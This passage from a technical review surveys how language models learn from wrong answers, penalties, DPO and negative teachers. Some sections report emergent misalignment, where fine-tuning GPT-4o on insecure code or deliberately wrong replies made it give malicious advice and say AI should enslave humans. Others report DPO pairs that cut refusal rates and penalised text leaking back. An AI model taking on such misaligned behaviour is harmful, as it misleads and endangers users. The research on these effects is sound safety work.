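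*Facts Don't Speak Louder than Words* describes a similar experiment with a different result. Qwen3-4B wrote 16 solutions to each of 3,000 mathematics problems, 22,222 of them right and 25,778 wrong. Qwen2.5-7B scored 50.6% on MMLU-Pro after training on the right solutions and 48.7% after training on the wrong ones, whereas Tian and colleagues found a 21-point advantage for wrong solutions. Before any training, the same model scored 38.2% in this experiment and 26.6% in theirs, so the testing procedure affects scores considerably. The training also differed, with three passes through the data instead of twenty, but that cannot be the whole explanation, because Tian and colleagues already had a 14-point gap after five passes.

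Across four students in the newer experiment, training on wrong solutions still gave about 95% of the improvement in mathematics that came from training on right ones. The students did not just memorise the errors. Qwen3-4B-Base improved by 21.5 points on the problems whose wrong solutions it had studied, compared with 23.3 points for a student trained on right solutions to those problems.

The researchers' explanation is that fine-tuning on long solutions mainly teaches a way of working, such as breaking a problem into parts and sustaining a long derivation, and that the facts come from the student model itself. In support, they trained an 8-billion-parameter model only on 444 problems it could already solve at least seven times out of eight. It improved about as much as a model trained on 3,000 random problems. They warn that many of their wrong solutions were nearly correct, with a slip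 in arithmetic or a wrong index near the end, so the result applies to local errors and not to reasoning that has collapsed.

The fewer right solutions there were, the more it helped to add wrong ones. A small student model trained on 512 right solutions averaged 20.4% on mathematics tests, and adding five wrong solutions for every right one raised this to 26.4%. The larger set also gave the model six times as many training steps, so some of the gain may have come from longer training.

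### Which errors can a student tolerate?

Other researchers have damaged good solutions on purpose to find out what a student actually learns from them. Li, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Can Easily Learn to Reason from Demonstrations*, started with 4,618 right solutions by QwQ-32B-Preview, a model that writes long reasoning with frequent self-checks. They changed the solutions in different ways and fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on each version. The average accuracy on four mathematics tests was:

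| Training text | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | 56.7 |
| Right solutions | 66.3 |
| Same number of solutions with wrong answers | 63.1 |
| Right solutions, 70% of digits replaced at random | 62.0 |
| Right solutions, all digits replaced at random | 2.7 |
| Right solutions, all steps shuffled | 56.1 |
| Right solutions, all reasoning steps deleted, final explanation kept | 49.5 |

Li and colleagues conclude that the structure of a solution matters and its content hardly does, but their results support a weaker claim. Solutions with wrong answers gave two-thirds of the improvement that solutions with right answers gave, so correctness helped. Replacing every digit was also far worse than shuffling every step, so content matters a great deal once none of it is reliable. The student could apparently learn despite some random digits as long as enough correct ones remained.

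Chandra, Agrawal and colleagues (2025), in *Shape of Thought*, tested a more damaging kind of error. They had Gemma-2-27B write solutions full of invented formulas and false lemmas, mixed these with solutions that reached the right answer, and trained the smaller Gemma-2-2B on the mixtures. On a test of competition mathematics, the smaller model scored 23% when none of the training solutions were flawed, 18% when a quarter were, 14% at half, 12% at three-quarters and 8% when all were. It scored 12% without this training, so training only on flawed solutions made it worse.

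Ordinary wrong solutions from the same teacher were much less harmful and gave 19%. Chandra and colleagues read ten of them and found six had only minor problems. They also cite Havrilla and Iyer (2024), who found that language models tolerate many isolated miscalculations in training text but are sensitive to even a few logical errors that spoil every later step.

The effect of training on wrong solutions also depends on the task. In Countdown, a player combines three or four given numbers with basic arithmetic to reach a target, and a sequence of operations that misses the target has little value. Gemma-2-2B solved 36% of these puzzles after training on right solutions and 16% after training on wrong ones. Two other student models showed similar gaps.

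*Shape of Thought* found that wrong solutions by a model can teach more than right solutions by people. On grade-school problems, Gemma-2-2B scored 29% after training on human solutions and 40% after training on the model's wrong ones. But these solutions differ in style as well as correctness. When Gemma-2-27B reworded the human solutions to the competition problems without changing their content, the 9-billion-parameter student's score rose from 30% to 37%, higher than with any other training set. Student models seem to learn more easily from text that resembles what they would write themselves, as wrong solutions by a related model do.

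### Is it worth filtering by final answer?

If students tolerate wrong solutions, developers may not need to remove them. Guha, Marten and colleagues (2025) tested this in *OpenThoughts* while building a public set of reasoning examples. They generated 63,200 answers to mathematics questions, reduced them to 31,600 by various rules, and fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter model on each selection. Averaged over eight tests of mathematics, code and science, the model scored 41.6% when trained on a random half of the answers, 40.0% when trained on answers that a GPT model had checked, and 41.9% when trained on all 63,200. Some filters did slightly better for code and science questions, but none clearly improved on keeping everything, so they did not filter answers in their final set of 1.2 million examples.

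*Hint Tuning* (2026) reports a larger benefit from keeping failed attempts in the training data. A model trained on all of the roughly 1,000 collected attempts solved 50.0% of the problems in the 2025 AIME competition, while one trained on only the 421 correct attempts solved 43.3%. The difference is two problems out of thirty, and the unfiltered set was more than twice as large. However, the paper does identify a drawback of filtering, which removed many of the long explorations of hard problems and left attempts that varied much less in length.

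A filter on final answers also lets bad reasoning through. Chandra and colleagues found fundamental flaws in four of the ten correct-answer solutions they read from Gemma-2-27B. One of these, for a question about how many ways a student can choose four courses, counted some choices twice and missed others but still reached the correct total of 9. *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* (2026) measured the problem on grade-school mathematics whose steps a program can check. On the hardest problems, 31.6% of the correct answers came with invalid reasoning, and more than half of the invalid solutions passed every check of syntax and arithmetic. "Right" and "wrong" training sets therefore both contain good and bad steps, which helps explain why swapping one for the other often changes so little.

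Checking a coding agent's attempt usually means running the project's tests, which require a lot of setup. *SERA* (Shen, Tormoen and colleagues, 2026) replaces the tests with a comparison that needs less setup. A teacher model changes a piece of software, describes the change, then tries to reproduce it from the description alone. The score is the share of lines in the first change that reappear in the second. A score of 1 means a full match, and developers can set any lower threshold for keeping an attempt.

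Shen and colleagues trained a 32-billion-parameter model on attempts selected with thresholds from 0, which keeps everything, to 1. With up to 7,400 attempts, all the thresholds gave similar results on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software problems. Their statistical test found no significant difference (p = 0.066), but it used only a few runs per threshold and the estimated effect was not small, so they may have missed a modest benefit from strict checking. The reasoning text clearly mattered. When they deleted it from the attempts and kept only the agent's actions, the success rate fell from 41% to 23%. They expect checking to become more important once a model has learned the basic skills it can get from unchecked attempts.

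### When imitation teaches the mistake

Errors that differ from one example to the next partly cancel out, because no single wrong step is reinforced often, while the sound steps around them recur. When many examples contain the same error, training reinforces it each time. Fine-tuning on the eight coat solutions would teach the mistaken idea that the two price changes offset each other as often as it taught the correct method.

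The most serious known case of this concerns behaviour, not accuracy. In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o to write code with security holes without telling the user. The model then behaved badly in conversations that had nothing to do with code, for example by giving malicious advice and stating that AI should enslave humans. They call this spread from a narrow fault to general bad behaviour "emergent misalignment".

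*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), a study from OpenAI, found that ordinary wrong answers have the same effect. The researchers had GPT-4o write 6,000 user questions in each of eight fields, including health, law, personal finance and mathematics, along with correct, obviously wrong and subtly wrong replies. Fine-tuning on the wrong replies in any field made the model broadly misaligned, more so than the insecure code had. Subtly wrong replies caused slightly more misalignment than obviously wrong ones, such as telling someone never to see a doctor, so a quick look through the data is poor protection.

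GPT-4o wrote these replies to be wrong, so they consistently show an assistant misleading its user, whereas a failed attempt at a mathematics problem shows a model trying to help and making a mistake. An experiment by Betley and colleagues suggests that this difference matters, because the same kind of insecure code did not make the model misaligned when the user in the training examples asked for it for a computer security class. Even so, the experiments on wrong mathematics solutions measured accuracy, which would not reveal a change in how the student treats people.

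The OpenAI researchers also found that fine-tuning a misaligned model on just a few hundred harmless examples largely restored its normal behaviour. But a developer who trains on unfiltered data would first have to notice the problem, by testing how the model behaves on subjects far from the training data as well as checking its score.

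## What happens when a model is trained to avoid a wrong answer?

Fine-tuning on a failed attempt raises the probability of everything in it, including the mistakes. Training can instead lower the probability of the failed attempt. A model's probabilities must add up to one, so whatever probability this penalty takes from a wrong answer goes to other answers. Unlike imitation, the penalty does not specify which ones.

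### Where the lost probability goes

Suppose a model choosing the next word of a solution gives a wrong word a probability of 0.6 and two other words 0.3 and 0.1. Zhu, Xia and colleagues (2025), in *The Surprising Effectiveness of Negative Reinforcement in LLM Reasoning*, worked out how a penalty that lowers the wrong word's probability p changes the words' logits. The wrong word's logit falls in proportion to p(1 − p), which is 0.24 here. Every other word's logit rises in proportion to p times that word's own probability, which is 0.18 for the first and 0.06 for the second.

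With a step size of 1, the three logits change by −0.24, +0.18 and +0.06, and the probabilities become about 0.50, 0.38 and 0.11. The word that started at 0.3 receives most of the probability that the wrong word loses. The penalty has worked well if that is the right word, but if the right word started at 0.1, it has gained only about 0.01.

Repeating the update makes this worse. After ten updates the probabilities are about 0.08 for the wrong word, 0.83 for the runner-up and 0.09 for the third word, which ends up slightly less likely than when it started. Ruling out the wrong word and rescaling the others, as in the information arithmetic, would have left them at 0.75 and 0.25. Updating the logits favours the runner-up much more strongly.

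Zhu and colleagues see this as a strength, because the penalty re-ranks answers that the model already gives a reasonable probability, without changing its general knowledge. For the same reason, a penalty is a poor way to teach an answer that the model gives a low probability.

Penalising an unlikely word can even hurt other unlikely words. YSS, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *A Gradient Perspective on RLVR Stability and Winner Advantage Policy Optimization*, derived the change in the probability of any other word i after a small policy-gradient step:

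Δp(i) ≈ η × A × p(i) × (C − p(s) − p(i))

Here s is the word the model wrote, A is the advantage (negative for a wrong attempt), η is the step size and C is the sum of the squared probabilities, which is 0.46 in the example. If the model writes the word with probability 0.1 and training penalises it, the word at 0.3 also loses a little probability, and the word at 0.6 gains all the probability the other two lose.

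### Three penalties compared

Training can lower a wrong word's probability p by minimizing log p, p itself, or the unlikelihood loss, −log(1 − p). Minimizing log p is the exact reverse of imitation, and researchers often call it gradient ascent because it increases the usual loss. All three objectives raise the other logits in the same proportions, but the sizes of their gradients differ greatly.

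| What training lowers | Push on the wrong word's logit | At p = 0.99 | At p = 0.5 | At p = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| log p | 1 − p | 0.01 | 0.50 | 0.99 |
| −log(1 − p) (unlikelihood) | p | 0.99 | 0.50 | 0.01 |
| p | p(1 − p) | 0.01 | 0.25 | 0.01 |

Lowering log p, where p is the probability the model gives a wrong word, pushes hardest on words that are already very unlikely. Unlikelihood training pushes hardest on words with high probability, and less as the probability falls. Lowering p itself pushes hardest on words with intermediate probability and hardly at all when p is near 0 or 1.

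A wrong solution is full of ordinary words that the model predicts with near certainty, such as the end of a common phrase. Zhu and colleagues point out that the weak push near p = 0.99 leaves this basic knowledge intact. But it also makes two of the three penalties slow to correct confident mistakes, even though learning that a confident answer is wrong provides the most information.

### Why a fixed set of wrong answers can wreck a model

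Suppose a developer stores the three coat solutions that end at 80 and repeatedly trains the model to lower their log probability. The push on a token's logit is 1 − p, where p is the token's probability, so it is still 0.9999 when p has fallen to 0.0001. Log p also has no minimum, so training has no natural stopping point. The logits keep falling, and because the same parameters produce every other logit, the model's other outputs change too.

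The clearest evidence comes from machine unlearning, which tries to remove particular data, such as private data, from a trained model. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Negative Preference Optimization*, applied gradient ascent to the text a model should forget. The model's general ability soon dropped to zero and its output became gibberish. Forgetting improved briefly and then got worse as well. They call this failure catastrophic collapse. In a simplified model, they proved that gradient ascent moves the parameters away from their starting point at a constant rate, however well the model has already forgotten the text.

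In *Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE*, Le Roux, Bellemare and colleagues (2025) found the same weakness in reinforcement learning on stored attempts. They trained Llama 3 8B on grade-school math problems, and the plain policy gradient caused a large fall in accuracy as the model moved away from the one that had written the attempts.

Fresh samples are safer than stored wrong answers because a model seldom produces answers that have low probability. Once the probability p of the answer 80 is down to 0.01, about one new attempt in a hundred contains it. The average push per attempt is then 0.01 × 0.99, or about 0.01, the same as when training lowers p directly. A stored copy gets the full push of 0.99 every time.

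In practice, reinforcement learning rarely uses completely fresh samples. Methods such as GRPO use each batch of attempts for several updates, and the model changes in between. These methods usually clip the update so that it stops pushing an attempt's probability once that probability has moved by a set fraction. Clipping does not always prevent collapse. Training still collapsed for one 3-billion-parameter model when YSS and colleagues clipped penalties more tightly.

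They then trained the same model on mathematics, applying only some of the word-level updates. Penalising likely words spread probability over so many alternatives that the output became random. Penalising unlikely words often helped at first, but later the model became overconfident and its output repetitive or generic. Zhu and colleagues also saw performance decline when they trained on failures alone for hundreds of updates.

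*Diagnosing and Stabilizing RLVR Training through Entropy Dynamics* (2026) found that collapse consistently comes with a sharp rise in entropy. Limiting updates according to their estimated effect on entropy made training more stable across several models and datasets. Numerical error may also contribute. The software that generates attempts and the software that trains on them compute slightly different probabilities. *Rethinking Sample Polarity in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2025) found that training on wrong attempts widens this gap.

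### Penalties that fade

*Neural Text Generation with Unlikelihood Training* (Welleck, Kulikov and colleagues, 2019) introduced unlikelihood training to stop language models from repeating themselves. Without it, when a model always chose its most probable next word, 44% of the four-word sequences in its text were repeats, compared with under 1% in human text. One model listed a few languages and then wrote "Portuguese" over and over.

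Unlikelihood training adds a penalty to ordinary training. At each position, the model learns to predict the true next word and is penalised for giving probability to words that have already appeared in the passage. Training on the true word shifts the probability removed from those words to the correct answer, which a penalty alone would not do. In a further stage, the model writes its own continuations and is penalised for any four-word sequence it repeats.

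Using both stages cut repetition from 44.2% to 5.8%. With beam search, which keeps several candidate texts and picks the most probable, repetition fell from 52.3% to 1.3%. The second stage took only 1,500 updates. Perplexity, a measure of prediction error on real text, rose slightly from 25.6 to 26.7. Crowdworkers preferred the new model's text to the original model's 82% of the time. About 60% of the time, they preferred it to text from two popular methods that avoid repetition without retraining, but this preference was not statistically significant.

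Unlikelihood training is well suited to fixing repetition. A model caught in a loop gives the repeated word a high probability, and unlikelihood training pushes hardest against high-probability words. The push disappears once the loop is broken. Wrong reasoning is harder to correct because most words in a wrong solution did not cause the error. Pei, Wei and colleagues (2026) warn in *Negative Self-Distillation* that plain unlikelihood training most heavily penalizes harmless words the model is confident about, such as punctuation. Their method uses a bounded penalty that applies only to selected words.

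Negative preference optimization (NPO), which Zhang and colleagues proposed for unlearning, keeps the log p penalty but multiplies it by a weight:

W = 2p^β / (p^β + p₀^β)

Here p is the current probability of the unwanted text, p₀ is its probability under the original model, and β is a positive constant. The weight starts at 1. If β is 1 and the text has become a hundred times less likely, the weight is about 0.02, so training now does little to lower its probability further. In the same simplified model, NPO's distance from the starting point grows only logarithmically with the number of updates.

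Zhang and colleagues tested NPO on TOFU, a benchmark in which a model learns the biographies of 200 invented authors and then has to forget some of them. A run succeeds if a statistical test cannot distinguish the model's answers from those of a model that never saw the forgotten biographies. When the model had to forget 5% of the authors, only NPO-based methods succeeded. At 10%, only NPO combined with ordinary training on the remaining biographies succeeded, and with tuning this combination also succeeded at 50% and 90%. When gradient ascent was used to forget 1% of the authors, it did best at the sixth update and then deteriorated sharply, so a developer would have to stop at exactly the right update.

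The results depended on both the ordinary training and the penalty. Giving the ordinary training more weight also improved forgetting, up to a point. Zhang and colleagues suspect that ordinary training preserves the form of an answer while negative preference optimization (NPO) removes the specific facts. The tests used invented biographies, so they show little about removing a flawed way of reasoning.

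Le Roux and colleagues use a similar weight for wrong attempts in reinforcement learning. They multiply each penalty by the attempt's current probability divided by its probability when it was written, capped at 1. Right attempts keep full weight, however unlikely they have become. On the math problems, this method kept improving after the plain policy gradient had failed and the clipped version had stalled. Le Roux and colleagues argue that common safeguards, such as stopping early or penalising distance from the original model, work by partly or fully ignoring wrong attempts, which limits how much the model can learn from them.

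### Pairing a wrong answer with a better one

Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains on pairs of responses to the same prompt, one preferred and one rejected. For each pair it minimises

loss = −log σ(β × [log (p(w) / p₀(w)) − log (p(l) / p₀(l))])

where w is the preferred response, l is the rejected one, and p and p₀ are their probabilities under the current and original models. As in GLOW's formula, σ turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. The loss falls as the preferred response gains on the rejected one, and the push weakens once the gap is wide.

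Part of DPO's benefit comes from penalizing the rejected response. *Preference Fine-Tuning of LLMs Should Leverage Suboptimal, On-Policy Data* (2024) found that DPO raised a model's reward-model scores much more than methods that only make the preferred response more likely, and that it moved the model further from its starting point. Training on freshly sampled responses generally worked better than training on a fixed dataset.

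However, the loss depends only on the gap between the preferred and rejected responses. If the preferred response falls from 0.10 to 0.05 while the rejected one falls from 0.10 to 0.001, the loss improves even though the model is now half as likely to give the preferred response. Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) call this likelihood displacement in *Unintentional Unalignment*. It is harmless if the probability goes to equally good responses, such as "yes" in place of "Yes", but it can also go to responses that mean the opposite.

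Training a model to prefer one answer over another can make the preferred answer less likely. In one experiment, each model was trained on a single prompt that asked whether it agreed with a statement. Training the 1-billion-parameter OLMo-1B to prefer "No" to "Never" reduced the probability of "No" from 0.85 to as low as 0.01 and sharply raised the probability of "Yes". Training Llama-3-8B to prefer "Sure" to "Yes" reduced the probability of "Sure" from 0.98 to 0.39, while words such as "Maybe" and "No" became more likely.

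DPO can make the preferred answer less likely because a model cannot adjust each logit separately. It computes each logit by comparing a vector for that word with a vector for the text so far, and changing the second vector moves every logit. If the logits could be adjusted separately, a DPO update on one-word answers would raise the preferred logit, lower the rejected one and leave the others alone, so the preferred word would always become more likely.

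A made-up example with one-number vectors shows how this training can go wrong. Suppose "Yes" has the value +1, "No" has −1 and "Never" has −2. Training the model to prefer "No" to "Never" moves the text's vector in the direction (−1) − (−2) = +1. With a step size of 1, the logits change by +1 for "Yes", −1 for "No" and −2 for "Never". The gap between "No" and "Never" widens as intended, but "Yes" gains the most. Real vectors have thousands of numbers, but Razin and colleagues' analysis follows the same logic. The more similar the model's vectors for the two responses are, the more probability the preferred one tends to lose.

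Training a model to avoid a wrong answer can partly undo its safety training. Razin and colleagues tried to use DPO to make two chat models better at refusing unsafe requests. Each model wrote two responses to every request, and for over 70% of requests both were refusals, so DPO trained the model to prefer one refusal to another. On the training requests, the refusal rate of Llama-3-8B-Instruct fell from 74.4% to 33.4%, and that of Gemma-2B-IT fell from 80.5% to 54.8%.

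Removing pairs of similar responses prevented the drop in refusal rates. The similarity score compares the model's internal vectors for the two responses in a pair. Training on only the 5% of pairs with the lowest scores raised refusal rates, and keeping up to 15% gave similar results. Adding an ordinary fine-tuning term for the preferred response also prevented the drop, but raised refusal rates by less. A simpler measure, the number of edits needed to turn one response into the other, did not predict which pairs caused displacement.

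This finding complicates the advice to train on near misses. Pairing a right solution with an almost identical wrong one shows where they differ, as Winston's arches did, but the model may also represent the two very similarly, and that is when DPO is most likely to lower the probability of the preferred solution. An error can be plausible without closely resembling the right answer, so a developer could choose wrong answers that the model often gives but that follow a different line of reasoning.

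Displacement is not always a practical problem. DPO has improved many models at following instructions, and Razin and colleagues infer that displacement is often benign there. Researchers have still proposed many fixes:

- DPO-Positive (Pal and colleagues, 2024) stops the preferred response from losing probability.
- Ren and Sutherland (2025) extend the ordinary fine-tuning that comes before DPO.
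- *Gradient-Gated DPO* (2026) makes the push on the rejected response depend on the current probabilities of the pair.
- *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* (2026) changes how the method measures distance from the original model.

*A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (2026) still calls displacement a critical issue for this family of methods. It suggests that similar pairs may contain useful information even when a loss based on the gap cannot use it safely. Hamdan and Yuret's two adapters avoid the problem because nothing pushes down the probabilities of the adapter that learns the right answers.

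### Does the model forget what it avoids?

A model has to recognise a particular text to give it an unusually low probability, so penalising the text could make the model store it while suppressing it. Roger (2023), in *LLMs Sometimes Generate Purely Negatively-Reinforced Text*, tested whether a model would ever use such text.

The experiment trained a small model, Pythia-160M, on random passwords, each made of 16 tokens from a set of 26. Roger first used DPO to train the model to prefer new random passwords to 2,560 specific ones when the prompt word was "regular". Each of the 2,560 appeared 60 times, always as text to avoid. Roger then trained the model to write 95% of them when the prompt word was "reverse", while the penalty after "regular" continued. The remaining 5% never appeared as text to produce.

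After "reverse", the model gave these remaining passwords a probability 13% higher than chance on average over eight runs, a statistically significant difference. It had apparently learned a general rule, to produce after "reverse" what it avoided after "regular", and applied it to passwords for which it had only received penalties.

The effect was tiny. A random guess has about one chance in 4 × 10²² of matching a given password, so a 13% improvement still leaves the chance practically zero. The effect also appeared only in some models, needed half of the network to stay frozen during the DPO stage, and disappeared when too many passwords were in the untrained group. The 13% figure was measured at the point in training when the passwords were most likely. The experiment shows that such a leak is possible, but not that it is a common risk. Roger's practical concern is sensitive information,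 such as a security flaw that a model found and was penalized for exploiting. Anyone who can see the model's probabilities might also recover avoided text by looking for unusually low values.

*Learning from Negative Examples* (2025) trained models on insecure code that came with explicit warnings not to use it. The models still wrote insecure code 76.7% of the time, compared with 83.3% after training on the same kind of code without warnings and 16.7% for the baseline. The ordinary training loss did not penalize the insecure code, so the models learned that such code tends to follow a warning. Describing a failure as a mistake in the training text is not enough to make a model avoid it, so the developer has to change the loss.

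## Can a student model learn from a bad teacher, or from a good teacher's mistakes?

A developer can get the unwanted behaviour from a second model instead of storing wrong answers and penalising them. This is called negative distillation. One kind uses a negative teacher, and the other uses a capable teacher's wrong answers.

A negative teacher can assign probabilities to any text, including text the student has just written, so it gives more information than a list of wrong answers.

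### A teacher that gives dull replies

Small dialogue models tend to give replies such as "I don't know", because the same reply follows many different remarks in their training data. Li, Feng and colleagues (2022), in *Diversifying Neural Dialogue Generation via Negative Distillation*, built a negative teacher with this fault. They scored each reply in the data by its source entropy, which is zero if the reply follows only one remark and rises as it follows more. Five replies like "I don't know" scored between 6.8 and 12.1, against a median of 0.92. They then trained the teacher only on the highest-scoring half of the conversations.

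The student learns from all the conversations, with an added loss for each word it predicts:

loss = −Σ q(v) log(1 − p(v))

Here q(v) is the negative teacher's probability for word v and p(v) is the student's. This is the unlikelihood loss with every word weighted by how strongly the negative teacher favours it. Further terms push the two models' internal calculations apart. The weight on all these terms starts near zero so that the student can first learn to reply at all. The weight then rises and falls again.

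On a set of everyday conversations, the share of distinct three-word sequences in the replies rose from 5.8% to 14.5%. Two older methods, which penalise frequent replies or frequent words, reached 7.6% and 8.8%, but their replies overlapped much less with what people had said. Three annotators judged 50 of the new replies against the ordinary model's and found them more informative in 77% of cases and less informative in 4%. On film subtitles the gain was smaller, from 1.5% to 2.2%.

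Most of the benefit on the everyday conversations came from the internal loss terms. When Li and colleagues removed the term that compares the models' hidden states, the figure fell from 14.5% to 6.8%, close to the ordinary model. Removing the word-level loss lowered it only to 10.8%.

### A model told to be careless

Negative Self-Distillation, which Pei and colleagues published in 2026, needs no separately trained teacher. The model becomes its own negative teacher when it reads a bad instruction. The method works as follows:

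1. The student writes one solution to a problem. The method never uses the correct answer.
2. The student reads the problem and its own solution, then writes a short instruction that would lead to a plausible mistake. The instruction starts with "You are a student who", describes a bad habit, recommends a shortcut and forbids the check that would catch the error.
3. Two frozen copies of the original model calculate the probability of each word in the student's solution. The reference copy sees only the problem. The negative teacher also sees the careless instruction.
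4. A gate measures how much the instruction raised each word's probability: G = max(0, p_neg − p_ref). If the instruction made the word less likely, the gate is zero.
5. Training lowers the student's probability for words with a positive gate, while an anchor limits how far the student moves from the original model.

The loss for each word is

G / (2 − p) + α × p_ref × log(p_ref / p)

where p is the student's current probability for the word and α is 0.01. The fraction 1 / (2 − p) is the unlikelihood loss after the function σ has squeezed it, and it always lies between 0.5 and 1. The push on the word's logit is G × p(1 − p) / (2 − p)², which is largest when p is two-thirds and almost vanishes near 0 and 1. This largely spares routine words such as punctuation.

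In the coat problem, suppose the student writes that the two price changes "cancel". The reference copy assigns this word a probability of 0.3 and the negative teacher assigns it 0.7, so the gate is 0.4. If the student also starts at 0.3, the penalty pushes the word's probability down with a strength of about 0.029, while the anchor pushes it up with a strength of about 0.002. As the probability falls, the penalty weakens faster than the anchor, and the two balance at about 0.03. For a comma to which the two copies assign probabilities of 0.985 and 0.99, the gate is only 0.005. When Pei and colleagues removed the anchor, the student drifted sharply from the original model and the gate stopped working about 120 steps into training.

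The gate cannot detect whether a word is wrong. If the careless instruction makes a correct step more likely, for example by leading the model straight to a correct calculation, training penalises that step too.

Pei and colleagues trained three Qwen3 models on competition mathematics and tested them on seven sets of problems. They compared the method with three others:

- On-policy self-distillation trains the student to match a copy of itself that has seen the correct solution.
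- Intuitor is a form of reinforcement learning that rewards a model's confidence in its own answers.
- TTRL rewards agreement with the most common answer among several attempts.

The average change in accuracy, in percentage points, was:

| Method | 1.7 billion parameters | 4 billion | 8 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negative Self-Distillation | +2.3 | +7.5 | +6.0 |
| On-policy self-distillation | +1.1 | +1.0 | +0.3 |
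| Intuitor | −0.5 | +1.3 | +1.9 |
| TTRL | +0.3 | +0.2 | −0.1 |

The largest gains came on hard competitions. The 4-billion-parameter model rose from 23.8% to 35.8% on the 2024 AIME, but only from 71.2% to 73.1% on MATH-500, a set of 500 easier problems. The comparison leaves out ordinary RLVR, which could have used the correct answers that come with the training problems. For every method, Pei and colleagues report scores from the saved version of the model that did best on a validation set, but they do not describe that set. If it overlapped with the tests, the scores would be too high, especially for methods whose accuracy fluctuates during training.

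The main tests also ran with Qwen3's thinking mode, in which the model reasons at length before it answers, switched off. With thinking on, the 4-billion-parameter model already solved 75.8% of the 2024 AIME before Negative Self-Distillation, which added 3.0 points on average across the seven tests. More than half of that average gain came from OlympiadBench, where accuracy rose from 45.9% to 57.9%. The large gains with thinking off may therefore come partly from restoring careful habits that the model already had. Consistent with this, the trained model used self-correcting words and phrases such as "wait" an average of 7.5 times per response, up from 3.6.

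### Does the bad teacher have to be bad in a particular way?

Pei and colleagues also tried replacing the careless instruction with an irrelevant Wikipedia passage, which worked about as well. In a version of the method that uses the policy gradient, the passage worked best at all three model sizes, with average gains of 5.0, 5.9 and 5.8 points on four tests. The passage describes no bad habit, so the tailored instructions cannot explain those gains. Pei and colleagues think irrelevant text weakens the model's reasoning in general, which would mean that any slightly worse copy of the model can serve as a negative teacher.

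Their check on the gate supports the same conclusion. They sorted words into "task" words, such as numbers and mathematical terms, and "style" words, such as connectives, hedges and punctuation. On average, the gate was 2.6 to 3.5 times as strong on style words as on task words. This is better than the 5.4 they measured for on-policy self-distillation, but the penalty still falls more on the student's phrasing than on its mathematics.

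Mendes, Park and Ritter (2026), in *Making Expert Reasoning Learnable with Self-Distillation*, chose their negative teacher for one fault. They wanted a model to learn from a few hundred expert solutions to hard problems. Experts skip steps that a human reader can fill in, so the model first rewrites each solution in detail while looking at the original. But because it can see the next result, it sometimes forces the derivation to reach that result, for example by ignoring the irrational part of a number.

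Their negative reference is the same model when it sees only the problem and a list of the expert's intermediate results. With the results but none of the reasoning, it tends to jump from one to the next. For each word, the student minimises

loss = KL(p ‖ t) − γ × KL(p ‖ n)

where p holds the student's probabilities, t those of a copy that sees the full solution, n those of the negative reference, and γ is between 0 and 1. If the student could set each probability freely and γ were 0.5, the loss would be lowest with p in proportion to t²/n. Suppose the copy that sees everything gives a careful step 0.6 and a jump 0.4, while the negative reference gives them 0.2 and 0.8. The student would then end at 0.9 for the careful step and 0.1 for the jump.

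Mendes and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model on 417 competition problems that it had failed in all 32 attempts. Their loss gave better results on new problems than copying the rewritten solutions, both on single attempts and on pass@128, the share of problems solved at least once in 128 attempts. Copying gave higher scores on the training problems, which fits the idea that it teaches shortcuts. However, the comparison does not show how much of the improvement came from the negative reference, because their loss also uses the teacher's full probabilities in place of the copied text.

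### Subtracting a worse model while generating

A bad model can also help without any training. *Contrastive Decoding* (2022) introduced a way of writing text with two models, a large "expert" and a small "amateur". At each step the system picks the word with the highest value of

log p_expert − log p_amateur

Mendes and colleagues' loss would also favour this if γ were 1. The reasoning is that small models produce short, repetitive or irrelevant text more often than large ones, so subtracting the small model's scores removes those tendencies from the large one. In one pair, the large model had 13 billion parameters and the small one had 125 million. Hamdan and Yuret use the same subtraction with two adapters to choose among given answers.

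Without a safeguard, the subtraction can favor nonsense. Suppose the expert gives a repeated phrase a probability of 0.4, a fresh and sensible word 0.3 and a nonsensical word 0.001, while the amateur gives them 0.5, 0.05 and 0.00001. The differences in log probability are −0.2, 1.8 and 4.6, so the nonsensical word scores highest. The method therefore scores only words to which the expert gives at least a fraction α of its top probability, a rule that *An Empirical Study On Contrastive Search And Contrastive Decoding* (2022) sets out in full. With α at 0.1, the cutoff here is 0.04, which excludes the nonsensical word and leaves the sensible word with the highest score.

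*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists two drawbacks of contrastive decoding, the doubled computation from running two models and the sensitivity to the choice of amateur model and α. When the amateur is a hundredth of the expert's size, though, the total computation is far less than double.

Image generators use a similar method. A diffusion model starts from random noise and repeatedly estimates what the clean image looks like. Karras and colleagues (2024), in *Guiding a Diffusion Model with a Bad Version of Itself*, run a smaller, less trained version of the model alongside the good one and combine the two:

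estimate = good + (w − 1) × (good − bad)

With w above 1, the estimate moves past the good model's output, away from the bad model's. Where the two outputs are the same, the estimate doesn't change. Karras and colleagues call this autoguidance. On small images from ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs, it achieved a record FID of 1.01. FID measures how much generated images differ statistically from real ones, and lower is better. Autoguidance worked only if both models had the same kind of weakness, and it gave no benefit when Karras and colleagues damaged the two models in different ways. A negative teacher made from the student itself probably meets this condition, since it is likely to exaggerate faults the student already has.

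Neon, a method by Alemohammad, Wang and Baraniuk (2025), removes the need to run a second model. It fine-tunes an image generator on its own output, which makes the generator worse, and then moves the parameters the opposite way:

new parameters = original + w × (original − self-trained)

According to the Neon paper, image generators tend to produce images to which they already assign high probability, so training on those images strengthens the bias, and reversing the change that training makes to the model weakens it. Neon brought one existing model to an FID of 1.02 on larger ImageNet images with 0.36% more training computation.

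### A capable teacher's wrong answers

In *Turning Dust into Gold*, Li, Yuan and colleagues (2024) tried to train a student to copy the useful parts of a capable teacher's wrong solutions and avoid the rest. The teacher, GPT-3.5, wrote eight solutions to each problem in MATH, a set of competition problems, and the researchers sorted the solutions by final answer. The student was LLaMA-7B, a weak model by current standards.

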